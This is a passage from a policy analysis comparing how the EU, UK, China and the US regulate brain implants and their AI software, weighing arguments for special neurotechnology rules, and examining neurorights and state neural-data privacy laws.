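For many implants, the high-risk duties will apply later than August 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model before then can keep selling that model without meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A surgeon could therefore implant a new device in 2035 whose AI has never had to meet them. Even so, AI intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which may include some older implants if public hospitals count as public authorities.

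This gives a company a reason to put a first version on sale before the deadline and then change it as little as possible. This strategy would suit a stimulator better than a BCI, whose decoder needs regular retraining. The Omnibus does not specify when retraining becomes a significant change in design.

### The argument over two sets of rules

Manufacturers wanted only device law to contain the AI duties, and the European Parliament agreed. Medical Device Network reports that on 26 March 2026 Parliament voted by a large majority to move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of regulated products. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products in Section B, and the EU is supposed to write similar requirements into the law for each type of product instead.

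The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to keep both laws applying in parallel, and MedTech Europe acknowledges that the Council won. Under the compromise, the Commission is to limit individual AI duties where device law already covers them to the same standard. Industrial machinery did move to Section B, but the Commission must add AI requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

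The argument has now moved to a proposed reform of device law, COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025. The proposal followed an evaluation that found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks under the current rules, according to *Medical devices*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026). It would also amend the AI Act's product list, as its full title shows (European Commission, *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules*, 2025). Taylor Wessing expects this to make device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent.

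The proposal is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council must still agree on a single text. Parliament's public health committee voted on its version on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, that version keeps most of the Commission's text, with some changes. The Council adopted its own negotiating position on 8 December.

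After the committee vote, TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its statement on the Council's position, *Medizinprodukte*, repeats the warning and suggests reducing checks only for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety. Some of the association's members are notified bodies, which earn money from these checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money from fewer checks.

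Implant manufacturers have a good argument against duplicate checks, because a notified body already reads the whole technical file for a class III device. But the MDR has only general requirements for software, and no specific rule that training data must be representative or that a system must log its own behaviour. If medical devices leave Section A, patients will have those protections only if the EU writes them into device law. The machinery compromise includes a deadline for the equivalent step, and a final device text without one could leave a gap in protection.

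### Manipulation and emotion recognition

The AI Act's bans apply regardless of any change to the timetable for its high-risk rules. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The preamble mentions machine-brain interfaces as a technology that could make such manipulation easier.

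Ordinary treatment is very unlikely to break this ban. DBS can change a person's mood or behaviour without the person noticing each pulse, but the patient knows about the treatment and has agreed to it. Under the preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, such as the requirement for explicit consent. The preamble's examples are psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, but the same reasoning applies to DBS for a medical condition, and Platt gives DBS as an example of this exception.

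The ban might matter if a company used an implant for something other than treatment. For example, a stimulator's software might learn to make its user feel slightly better after buying an upgrade. The user's consent to treatment for Parkinson's disease would not be a defence. A regulator would still need to show that the software distorted the user's choices and was likely to cause significant harm, which could be difficult if the effect were small.

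The rules on emotion recognition could affect more implants. The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, it treats emotion recognition as high-risk, and deployers must inform the people they use it on.

The definition covers systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which include physiological characteristics. It probably doesn't cover a BCI that works out which way someone intends to move a cursor, although a literal reading could, because the preamble's examples are feelings such as happiness, anger and shame. An experimental stimulator that estimated a depressed patient's mood from brain activity would fit the definition much more clearly. The patient could use it at work under the exception for medical purposes, but an employer could not rely on that exception to use the same readings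 to find out whether the patient was enjoying a meeting.

Such a stimulator would also fall into two high-risk groups with different start dates. The duties for emotion recognition begin on 2 December 2027, eight months before those for AI in medical devices. Under the Omnibus, the manufacturer should follow the assessment procedure in device law. The Omnibus does not make clear which date applies, so a cautious manufacturer would prepare for the earlier one.

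### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's main device law, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, still follows older EU directives that the MDR has replaced. British "approved bodies" do the same job as notified bodies, but Great Britain also accepts implants with a CE mark, so an implant that has passed a European assessment can reach British patients without a second one. Under transitional rules, this acceptance ends in June 2030 for devices certified under the MDR, but the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has proposed extending it indefinitely.

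EU device law still applies in Northern Ireland, so the EU's reform matters in the UK too. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* covers both the changes to device law and the change to the AI Act's product list.

A company that wants to test an unapproved implant in Britain must notify the MHRA at least 60 days before the study starts, and the agency can object. The study also needs a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee. These rules apply to Neuralink's study in London and Newcastle just as they would to a trial of a new pacemaker.

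In 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an independent committee set up to advise ministers on new technology, recommended that medical-device rules cover devices that modulate the brain even when companies sell them for non-medical purposes. This would mainly affect products such as headsets that promise better concentration, because the rules already cover implants that treat disease.

The main British changes since then have applied to medical devices or medical AI in general. In 2024 the MHRA started AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator test AI devices together to find where the existing rules cause problems. Stronger duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in Great Britain in June 2025. That September the MHRA launched a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

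Britain has no counterpart to the AI Act. Manufacturers therefore have one less law to follow, but a British patient's protection from a badly trained decoder depends on how thoroughly an assessor applies general device rules. If the assessor is an EU notified body, British patients may still benefit from the AI Act's requirements, because a company is unlikely to build a separate decoder for Britain.

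### China

China was the first country to approve an implanted BCI for movement that can be used routinely outside a trial. In March 2026, its National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) approved NEO, which Neuracle Medical Technology of Shanghai makes and developed with Tsinghua University. NEO is for people who have lost the use of their hands after a spinal cord injury between the C2 and C6 levels of the neck. *China’s First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) reports that NEO decodes signals from eight sensors to control an air-powered glove, which helps the patient move the hand.

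The implant is about the size of a coin and sits on the dura mater, the tough membrane around the brain. It does not enter brain tissue, so it is less invasive than Neuralink's threads. It also has far fewer sensors and a much simpler task than a speech BCI. The approval does not show that China would accept a device like Neuralink's on similar evidence.

Neither Dhawan nor Platt reports how many people tested NEO, how long the researchers followed them or how much hand function the participants regained. Their accounts are therefore much better evidence of the Chinese system's speed than of how much proof it requires.

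NEO went through China's special review procedure for innovative devices. To qualify, a company must hold a Chinese patent on the device's core mechanism and show that the device's main working principle is new to China. Devices that used this procedure in 2024 took 180 days on average, about half the standard time. Dhawan puts the best American average at just over 300 days. These figures cover many kinds of device and exclude the years of testing before review. The patent condition shows that the procedure serves industrial policy as well as patients.

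China's National Healthcare Security Administration created billing categories for BCIs about a year before NEO's approval, with separate charges for implanting and removing an invasive BCI. It could do this because Chinese health authorities set prices for categories of procedure rather than named products, and can create a category before any product exists to fill it. When the NMPA approved NEO, the administration only had to place it in a category, and it assigned a billing code within 48 hours.

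A billing code lets a hospital charge for the procedure, but patients cannot tell from it how much of the bill insurance will pay. Having a code is still an advantage over the American system, where a company can win FDA approval and then take a long time to persuade insurers to cover the device. Soon after NEO's approval, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, announced a scheme called RAPID. It aims to coordinate FDA authorisation of breakthrough devices with national decisions on Medicare coverage.

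Platt reports that several Chinese ministries issued guidelines in August 2025 that call for major technical breakthroughs by 2027 and two or three globally competitive BCI companies by 2030. China's current five-year plan also names BCIs as one of six industries for the state to develop. These are economic targets and add no protection for patients.

In China, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) reviews the safety of active implants as class III devices, the highest of three classes. Since 2022 it has had guidance on what companies should submit for devices that use AI, including information on training data and tests of the algorithm. In 2025 it also issued an industry standard on terminology for medical devices that use brain-computer interfaces, which took effect in January 2026. The standard provides a shared vocabulary that is useful for later standards, but it does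 not set a minimum for accuracy or for how long an implant must last.

China's ethics rules are more specific to BCIs than its product standards are. Since December 2023, national measures have required a second review by outside experts for clinical research that uses invasive BCIs to treat neurological or psychiatric disease, after the institution's own ethics committee has approved it. This could help to make up for committees' lack of BCI expertise, which is also a problem on American boards. Separate advisory guidelines from February 2024 favour research that restores lost abilities over research that enhances healthy people, and call for informed consent and respect for the user's autonomy.

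### Four systems side by side

All four systems require an outside review before a company can sell a permanent brain implant. They differ in who does the review and in whether the law sets separate duties for AI.

| Place | Who reviews | What triggers review | AI-specific duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | FDA; an ethics board also reviews trials | A significant-risk trial, or an application for approval or clearance to sell | No separate AI law for devices; FDA guidance on software and planned changes |
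| European Union | Notified body, usually with an expert panel for new class III implants; national authorities and ethics committees for trials | Any active implant, because all are in class III | AI Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028, if the software counts as AI and no exemption applies |
| Great Britain | Approved body, or an EU notified body for implants with a CE mark; MHRA and an ethics committee for trials | Any active implant going on sale, or a trial of an unapproved one | No separate AI law; general device rules apply |
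| China | NMPA; an ethics committee and then outside experts for trials of invasive BCIs as treatment | Registration of a class III device, or a clinical trial | NMPA guidance on training data and algorithm testing |

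## Whether brain implants should be regulated like other medical devices

Most of the rules for brain implants also apply to pacemakers and artificial hips. Only a few single out the brain, such as the EU's strict class for short-term surgical devices that touch the central nervous system and China's second expert review of BCI trials. Neuroexceptionalism is the view that technology needs stricter or separate rules if it acts on the brain. Its supporters want more rules like these.

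One argument for regulating brain implants differently from other medical devices is that a faulty one might change who someone is, because a person's memories, desires and character depend on the brain in a way that they do not depend on a hip or even a heart. Richard Saver, a law professor, and Jeffrey Saver, a neurologist, find this reaction understandable but think it would lead to bad rules.

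### The case for treating implants like other devices

Saver and Saver ask whether neural implants should face stricter rules than other medical treatments. They take each problem that people associate with brain implants and look for it elsewhere in medicine.

One of these problems is weak testing before sale. Critics have wanted to replace the 510(k) route for years, often because of devices unrelated to the brain, such as the power morcellator, which surgeons use to cut up tissue inside the abdomen for removal through a small incision. The FDA allowed several morcellators onto the market, and decades passed before information about their serious risks emerged. If the route is too weak for brain implants, it is too weak for other devices too. US law accepts less testing of devices than of drugs so that patients can get devices sooner, and Saver and Saver see no good reason to strike a different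 balance for the brain alone.

They make similar comparisons for other concerns:

| Concern about brain implants | What Saver and Saver compare it with | Limit of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in personality or mood | Antidepressants, and steroids for asthma or allergies, can cause them too | Patients can usually stop a drug without surgery |
| Permanence | Pacemakers and breast implants raise the same difficulty | Neither acts directly on the brain |
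| Participants forget what researchers told them | People also forget what they heard before hip replacements or trials of antibiotics | Someone with an implant may have to live with the forgotten terms for decades |
| Loss of privacy | A simple prescription can reveal a patient's mental state | An implant may record continuously |
| Deep attachment to the device | People become attached to heart implants, artificial limbs and breast reconstructions | Fewer clinics can look after an experimental brain implant |
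| Desperate volunteers | People with advanced cancer join trials for the same reason | None that is obvious |

They add that an implant can restore some privacy. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, had depended on other people for simple tasks such as starting a game, but with the implant he could do them alone.

Each comparison is reasonable on its own, but Saver and Saver compare implants to a different treatment in almost every row of their table. An antidepressant can alter someone's personality and a pacemaker leaves hardware in the body, but neither does both. An experimental stimulator for depression may do both, and may also need a specialist team to keep it working.

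They answer part of this objection by arguing that drugs can have permanent effects too. They cite a population study in which people who took benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, for more than three months were more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease later. This is weak support, because doctors prescribe these drugs for anxiety and poor sleep, which can be early signs of Alzheimer's. They also describe people with Parkinson's disease who sued the drug company Amgen when it stopped supplying an experimental treatment. But surgeons had run tubes into those patients' brains to deliver the drug, so the case resembles an implant more than a pill.

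Saver and Saver conclude that most of the differences are "matters of degree". That may be right, but differences of degree can justify different rules, and the FDA's three device classes are based on degrees of risk. A better argument for regulating brain implants like other devices is that the riskiest implants are already in class III, so the law accounts for at least some of the difference.

A rule could also apply to any implant with the features that cause problems, whether or not it is in the brain. For example, Congress could require long-term support for any implant that surgeons cannot safely remove and that only its manufacturer can maintain. This would cover many brain implants and perhaps some heart devices.

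Saver and Saver's other main argument is that special rules would deter companies from making useful treatments. A company that could develop either a heart device or a brain device might choose the heart device if the brain device required longer trials or lifelong support for patients. Regulators might also exaggerate remote dangers to justify the extra rules, which could frighten patients away from implants that would help them.

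The prediction that stricter rules would stop projects is plausible, but its proponents give no figures for how many projects such rules have stopped or would stop. China's second expert review did not prevent the approval of the NEO implant, but China also gave NEO a fast review, and one approval does not show how many other projects never began.

Saver and Saver do recommend some special treatment for neural implants, including a mandatory public registry and short feasibility studies. They also want the industry to agree on standards that would let one company's parts work with another's, since replacing a battery would be much easier if every company used the same kind. One of their reasons for special treatment is that neural implants are at an earlier stage than pacemakers, a difference that would matter less as the technology matures. However, they want every technology that might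 leave participants stranded to have a plan for support after a trial.

### The comparison with HIV and genetic testing

Legislators have made exceptional rules for parts of medicine before. Many people argued that the results of HIV and genetic tests were more sensitive than other medical information because they could expose someone to stigma or discrimination, and legislators responded with separate laws on confidentiality and reporting.

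Support for this approach has since declined, according to Saver and Saver. Critics ask whether separate rules keep treatments out of ordinary health care, and some argue that treating HIV as exceptional helped entrench inequalities. Saver and Saver think that opinion on brain technology may be starting to move the same way. Sceptics doubt that anyone will be able to read a person's private thoughts or that brain data can reliably predict what someone will do. They also point out that someone's Google search history can be very revealing.

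This comparison works better for data than for devices. The HIV and genetic laws dealt mainly with what happened to a test result, so they offer little guidance on how long a company should have to support a brain implant.

The history of HIV also allows a more favourable view of special rules, which may have been right when legislators adopted them and wrong ten or twenty years later. Once effective drugs existed, keeping HIV testing apart from ordinary care did more harm, because people who did not know they had the virus missed out on treatment. If that is what happened, a sensible law for BCIs might expire after a set period unless legislators chose to renew it.

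### Why losing support might be different

Foulkes and colleagues argue that disputes over support after a trial are "sui generis", or of their own kind, when the trial involves a brain implant. They say that participants are uniquely vulnerable, for six reasons:

- They usually have a severe illness that other treatments have failed to control.
- Putting in, repairing or removing the implant requires surgery.
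- Only a few research centres, or the manufacturer, may be able to maintain it.
- It can become part of someone's sense of self, especially if it restores speech, movement or emotional stability.
- Participants may not have understood at the start that support could end.
- They often have no other treatment to go back to.

These problems make one another worse. DBS can suppress the symptoms of depression, but it does not repair the brain circuits that cause them. One participant said, "If this turns off, I get sick again." Some patients' symptoms have come back worse than before stimulation. Even an implant that no longer works can make an MRI scan difficult, and having a DBS device can exclude someone from other trials. A participant may therefore end up worse off than if they had never joined the study.

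This last point is the best reason to treat brain implant trials differently from most drug trials. It is a weaker reason to treat them differently from trials of other implants, because someone who relies on an experimental heart pump might die if nobody maintained it. Foulkes and colleagues describe the harm to people with neural implants as "unprecedented and unparalleled", but they do not compare it with the harm to people who lose support for a heart device.

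They also concede that disputes over access after a trial are old and "look strikingly similar across settings". Participants expect care to continue, sponsors have made no binding promise, and nobody has agreed who will pay. The claim that implant disputes are unique is therefore more convincing about what participants could lose than about the legal problem.

Foulkes and colleagues also argue that if people see companies abandon research participants, they may lose trust and fewer may volunteer, which will slow progress. Saver and Saver predict almost the reverse, that duties of support will discourage companies. Both effects could be real. There is little sign so far that volunteers are staying away, since Foulkes and colleagues report that trial activity is at an all-time high.

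The two groups disagree less in practice than their wording suggests. Both want sponsors to plan and pay for support before a trial begins. They differ mainly on whether that duty should start with brain implants or cover every technology at once. Starting with implants would protect some people sooner, but it could leave equally vulnerable people in other trials unprotected until another law covers them.

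### Harms to identity and society

A different argument for special treatment concerns what the FDA can judge. In *Who, If Not the FDA, Should Regulate Implantable Brain-Computer Interface Devices?*, Binkley, Politz and Green (2021) discuss "spectrum use devices", which could both treat a disease and improve on normal abilities. They think treatment is very hard to distinguish from enhancement. Someone with a below-average IQ might say that a cognitive implant treats a deficit, while a deaf person who does not regard deafness as a deficit might see a cochlear implant as an enhancement.

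Binkley and colleagues accept that the FDA can measure whether such a device is safe and effective. But they deny that the agency is qualified to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks, because people value the same change differently. A person with ALS who rejects the stigma of disability might care little about better motor skills, while a young computer engineer might care a great deal about thinking faster. Some risks are also hard to measure, such as the psychological effect of losing an enhanced ability when a surgeon removes the implant.

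Binkley and colleagues also worry about society as a whole. Treating many sick people is unlikely to change society in unexpected ways, but improving the abilities of many healthy people might divide the population into "enhanced" and "standard" humans. They therefore want Congress to create a new federal body that would consider the good of both individuals and society. They oppose giving the job to a presidential bioethics commission, which they think would be too political.

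The argument about individual values does not strongly support creating a new regulator. FDA approval makes a device available, and a person with ALS who does not want it can refuse it. If people value its effects differently, it seems better to inform them well and let them choose. A new body would also have to make value judgments, and Binkley and colleagues admit that it is difficult to agree on what is good for society in a country as diverse as the United States. They do not explain how the new body would make better judgments than the FDA.

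Their argument about society is stronger, since the FDA's usual review doesn't consider unequal access to enhancement. Even a device approved only as a treatment might create such inequality. *Ambiguities in Neurotech Regulation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that the FDA leaves many decisions about an approved device to clinicians and their organisations, so a clinician might offer a memory implant to someone with an average memory.

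However, this concern has little bearing on the implants now in use, which are for people with an illness or disability. Binkley and colleagues agree that the FDA's role includes making sure a treatment's benefits exceed its risks. They are also unclear about how much they want to take away from the agency. In their abstract, they write that the FDA should not oversee BCI regulation, but in their conclusion they ask for a new body to "assist" in regulating the devices. The more modest proposal is easier to defend, since someone would still have to check for bleeding, infection and broken electrodes.

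Harm to identity is already a concern with DBS. Wilkins and colleagues suggest that implanted BCIs may need more specialised regulation, partly because changes in the brain can develop over long periods. But the FDA could address this without a new agency by requiring companies to follow patients for longer and to ask about personality as well as symptoms.

### Recommendations for networked implants

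Sirbu, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Next-Generation Implantable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, take a position between these views. They acknowledge that BCIs share many features with other implants, including the need for surgery and questions about data and AI software. But they argue that a new generation of BCIs will be too sophisticated for the existing rules, so they want to amend the rules for high-risk implants rather than replace them.

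Their evidence comes from two computer systems designed at Yale, where most of them work. HALO, a low-power processor for a brain-computer interface, can handle 46 megabits of data a second while using no more than 15 milliwatts. Power use matters because it produces heat, and warming brain tissue by more than about one degree Celsius can damage it. HALO saves power by dividing the work among small specialised units, and engineers can reprogram how data flows between them. HALO connects to only one region of the brain.

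SCALO is a wireless network of several implants, each with an adapted HALO processor. The implants can detect a seizure and stimulate the brain in response without outside help. They can also control an external device such as a prosthetic limb, or let a clinician request data and adjust the stimulation. If one implant loses contact with the others, the rest can keep working.

Sirbu and colleagues make nine recommendations for developers, although their introduction gives the number as six. The main ones are that developers should:

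- make the hardware flexible enough to last at least 12 to 15 years;
- let engineers update and repair the software without surgery;
- make the wireless connection work with common devices;
- design each implant in a network to keep working by itself;
- encrypt data as it leaves the implant, where there is enough power to do so;
- restrict network access to authorised people.

The case for encryption is particularly good because the HALO researchers identified seven contemporary BCIs that did not encrypt the data they stored or sent. But encryption and flexible hardware both use power, so a regulator that required both might leave less power for treatment. Because of this trade-off, Sirbu and colleagues would require encryption only where the implant can still do its job.

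These recommendations are sensible, but most would suit a pacemaker or an insulin pump just as well, which supports Saver and Saver's case. Sirbu and colleagues describe the limits on power and heat as unusually tight compared with those for servers and mobile devices, which does not show that BCIs need different rules from other implants.

The nine recommendations for policymakers are more specific to the brain, and several concern treatment. Where good reference data exist, as Sirbu and colleagues believe they do for Parkinson's disease, clinicians should stimulate the brain only up to a "normal" threshold. For psychiatric illness, clinicians should offer DBS only after other treatments have failed and should combine it with therapy. Enhancement should require special permission, much as the law restricts drugs with a high potential for abuse.

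A legal threshold for normal brain function could easily do harm. In the main trial of adaptive deep brain stimulation, some patients' judgments of which setting was better differed from what they had recorded in their diaries, so a law that fixes the right level of stimulation is likely to be wrong for some people.

The labeling proposal is more promising. Manufacturers would have to write three explanations of how a decoder works. Regulators would get enough technical detail to assign responsibility for a malfunction, clinicians would learn the limits of the data, and patients would learn what the implant sends and to whom. The labels would be useful for speech BCIs, whose users may not know how much of a sentence came from the language model.

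Sirbu and colleagues also want device law to explicitly cover "neurosecurity", meaning protection against attacks that could affect a person's mind or actions. They want criminal law to recognise neural activity as the origin of an act, so that someone who deliberately hits another person with a brain-controlled arm can be prosecuted even though no muscle moved. This distinguishes BCIs from other implants, but it is a matter for criminal courts and has little to do with device approval. They also propose protection for brain data and a new "neuroright" to psychological continuity.

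HALO and SCALO show what future implants might be able to do. Sirbu and colleagues report no results from patients using either system, so the designs cannot show how often networked implants cause harm or whether the FDA would fail to catch it. The designs are a good reason to prepare for such devices, but they are weaker evidence that the present rules have failed.

### What the public wants

The Pew survey that Saver and Saver cite seems at first sight to show strong support among Americans for stricter rules. Pew Research Center (2022) surveyed 10,260 US adults from 1 to 7 November 2021, drawing them from an online panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. In *AI and Human Enhancement*, 83% of respondents wanted brain chips to be tested to a higher standard than the existing one for medical devices, while 13% preferred the existing standard.

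Pew Research Center's survey drew responses from 89% of the panel members it invited. The margin of error for the full sample was 1.6 percentage points, so sampling error could not plausibly reverse a result of 83% to 13%. However, the cumulative response rate was only 3%, counting people who had declined to join the panel or had left it. Random recruitment and weighting reduce the resulting bias but cannot guarantee that participants think like people who did not take part.

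The question was again about enhancement, not treatment, but Saver and Saver use the result as evidence of attitudes to neural implants in general, and a later Pew Research Center article also gives the figure for "brain chips" without this qualification. When respondents were asked about implants that would help paralysed people to move, 77% were in favour and 8% were against. They were not asked whether those implants should face a higher testing standard.

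Respondents also knew little about the subject. Only 5% had heard a lot about using brain chips for enhancement, and another 32% had heard a little. Many of them probably did not know what the FDA requires of a class III device, so their answers cannot show that its requirements are too low. It is unclear whether those who wanted "a higher standard" meant longer trials, more participants or something else.

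Their views on government were much less one-sided. Half were more worried that government would not go far enough in regulating brain chips, while 47% were more worried it would go too far. Only 44% wanted federal agencies to have a major role in setting standards for the chips' use, compared with 65% for the people receiving them and 64% for the doctors implanting them. These results offer only weak support for the new federal body that Binkley and colleagues propose.

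Surveys can show whether people are likely to trust a decision, and a regulator that ignored such widespread caution about enhancement might find its approvals hard to defend. But surveys cannot establish whether brain implants are more dangerous than other implants, or whether stricter rules would make them safer.

### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much risk a person should be free to accept. The rest turns on questions that researchers could investigate:

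- Do people who lose support for a brain implant suffer more, or more often, than people who lose support for other implants? If not, there is little reason to give them separate protection.
- Do brain recordings reveal important things about a person that prescriptions, search histories and other records do not? Dhawan notes that questions about such inferences fall largely outside device approval, so a stricter FDA test might not deal with them.
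- Are regulators slower to notice failures in brain implants than in other high-risk devices? A similar record for both would favour reform of the whole system.
- Do extra duties make companies give up on useful implants, and does the fear of losing support keep volunteers out of trials? If both happen, which effect is larger?

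## Proposals to protect neural data and mental privacy by law

Device law controls whether a company can sell an implant, but does much less to control how the company uses the recordings. Some legislators and scholars want to protect neural data, or the mind itself, by name. Others would regulate inferences about mental states, whatever data they come from, or would require anyone who holds a person's brain data to put that person's interests first. Nearly all the law so far protects neural data by name.

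### Neurorights and their critics

Neurorights are proposed human rights that would specifically protect the brain and mind. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno suggested four: cognitive liberty (the freedom to use or refuse technology that acts on the mind), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group co-founded by the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, has its own list, including free will and fair access to mental enhancement.

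The best argument for special protection is that people cannot choose what an electrode picks up the way they choose what to write in an email. The Colorado General Assembly relied on this argument in *House Bill 24-1058* (2024). It found that collecting neural data always involves involuntary disclosure, and that users are unlikely to understand how much of it others can decode now or in the future. A patient who agrees to a recording today may therefore be agreeing to inferences that will only become possible later.

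Critics reply that existing rights already cover most of what these proposals would protect. International human rights law protects privacy and freedom of thought, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity. New rights that overlap with these could weaken them if courts inferred that the old ones had never protected the mind.

Some neurorights are also hard to apply. For example, a right to psychological continuity does not settle whose judgment counts when a patient and a relative disagree about a personality change after DBS. The critics seem right that a list of rights achieves little until someone works out who has which duties, and to whom.

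### Chile and UNESCO

In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) explains that the amendment requires science and technology to respect people's physical and psychological integrity. The amendment also requires legislators to protect especially brain activity and information derived from it. It sets no detailed duties for companies, so its effect depends on later legislation and on the courts.

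Chile's Supreme Court applied the amendment in August 2023. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, had bought a headset from the American company Emotiv, which stored recordings of his brain activity in its cloud. Girardi could not export them without a paid licence. Emotiv argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. The court held that Emotiv needed separate, express consent for research, ordered it to delete Girardi's data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

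The same reasoning could apply to recordings in an implant maker's cloud. Girardi might have won even without the amendment, because the court also relied on Chile's existing law on scientific research involving people, which already required consent.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology in November 2025. It is broader than Chile's amendment because it also covers non-neural data that allow inferences about mental states. According to Horiuchi, UNESCO asks governments to consider treating all such data as sensitive. The Recommendation also addresses companies that require people to hand over data to get a product, share data without a legal basis or explicit opt-in, or use data for targeted advertising without free and informed consent.

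The Recommendation is guidance that governments can ignore. It does not specify who would carry out each duty or what remedy a person would have.

### How four American states define neural data

Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut have each added neural data to an existing privacy law. Few legislators opposed these changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1223* (2024) records a Senate vote of 38 to 0, although the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed the bill. *US State Legislation to Protect Neural Data* (Collins, 2026) reports that Connecticut's broader privacy bill passed 33 to 2 in the Senate and 127 to 15 in the House.

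All four definitions cover information that comes from measuring the nervous system, but the rest of their wording differs:

| State | Which nervous system | Inferred data | Must the data identify someone? | Medical and research data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Central or peripheral | Excludes data "inferred from nonneural information" | No | Exempts data under health privacy law, most regulated research and some de-identified patient data |
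| Montana | Central or peripheral | Excludes "nonneural information", such as pupil dilation, motor activity and breathing rate | No | Exempts health data only on conditions; waives some rights in clinical trials |
| Connecticut | Central only | No express exclusion | No | Exempts data under federal health privacy law and regulated research |
| Colorado | Central or peripheral | No express exclusion, but a device must be able to process the data or help to do so | Unclear | Exempts data under federal health privacy law and regulated research |

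The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the network of nerves connecting them to the rest of the body. This difference matters for a wristband that reads signals in the forearm, but not for a brain implant, whose recordings come from the brain and so fit all four definitions. The California committee lists electrodes in brain tissue among the ways of measuring neural activity.

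California's definition of neural data excludes data inferred from nonneural information because almost any measurement of a person might otherwise count. All human behaviour ultimately results from nervous-system activity. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) gives the example of typing, in which the brain sends signals through the nerves to the hands.

The exclusion does not seem to apply to what a company infers from brain recordings, such as a mood score. Read literally, the definition might also include sentences a speech BCI produces. A messaging company could then hold neural data whenever someone used an implant to send a text, which legislators probably did not intend.

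Colorado's wording is the hardest to interpret. The act protects "biological data", which it limits to data that someone uses or intends to use "for identification purposes". It also says that biological data "includes neural data". Victory reads the limit as applying to neural data too. On that reading, the act protects very little neural data, because companies do not currently use it to identify people.

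But there is a good case for a wider reading. The act's opening declaration lists biological data and neural data as separate additions and attaches the identification condition only to biological data. The legislators also found that neural data always contains information that may link it to an identifiable person. A court might rely on either passage to protect all neural data, but a company could reasonably argue that the operative definition is narrower.

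The states also give people different kinds of control over their data. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) shows that Colorado requires consent before a company processes sensitive data, and Connecticut generally does too. In California, people must instead tell the business to limit its use of the data. California's extra protection applies only when a business collects or processes the data to infer characteristics about someone.

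For implants, the exemptions matter more than the definitions. Legislators in Colorado and Montana found that implants are typically already regulated as medical tools, and they were mainly worried about noninvasive products used outside medicine.

### An implant maker's cloud recordings

Suppose a company sells an approved stimulator for epilepsy. The implant sends recordings from patients' homes to the company's cloud, where neurologists review them. The company wants to sell some of the recordings to a software firm that is building a tool to detect depression.

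In California, the recordings are neural data, and the privacy act covers the company if its annual revenue exceeds $25 million. But the act's exemptions, which FindLaw reproduces, may exclude the recordings. The act does not apply to them if the company holds them on a hospital's behalf under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, if California's medical confidentiality law governs them, or if they come from a clinical trial that follows the usual ethics and privacy rules.

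The company could also de-identify the recordings to the federal standard before the sale. They would then be exempt unless someone identified the patients again.

If no exemption applies, a patient can tell the company to use the recordings only for what an average customer would reasonably expect from the service. Selling them to a developer of depression software would go well beyond that. But the patient has to know about the right and use it. The company might argue that it collected the signals to treat seizures, not to infer anything about the patient's character. This argument would be weak for the sale, since detecting depression means inferring something about the patient, but it might work for recordings the company only stored.

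The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) treats medical recordings more strictly. Health information under HIPAA is exempt only if the patient has given separate informed consent and can see the data, delete them and withdraw consent. The research exemption covers genetic data and biological samples but does not mention brain recordings. Morrison Foerster (2025) likewise finds that only two of the law's four exemptions explicitly apply to neurotechnology data.

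However, most of Montana's duties fall only on an "entity", which the law still defines as an organisation that offers consumer genetic tests or that collects, uses or analyses genetic data. An implant maker that handles only brain recordings would fall outside this definition. Victory suggests that legislators may have carried the definition over by accident when they added neural data to a law on genetic privacy.

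The law might still cover the company if it keeps genetic data, which Montana defines as any data about a person's genetic characteristics, in any format. Some forms of epilepsy have a genetic cause, so a company that kept patients' genetic test results might count as an entity under the law. It would then need express consent to sell the recordings and separate express consent to pass them to a named third party. It could not store them in a country that the United States has designated a foreign adversary.

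If the recordings came from a trial, Montana would require a separate written consent form in at least 12-point type. But the form would have to tell participants that they had no right to see their data afterwards, so a participant could lose a right that an ordinary patient would keep.

So the same sale might escape both laws. California's law covers the company but may exempt the recordings. Montana's probably doesn't apply to the company, even though it covers the recordings.

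### New laws in 2026 and the MIND Act

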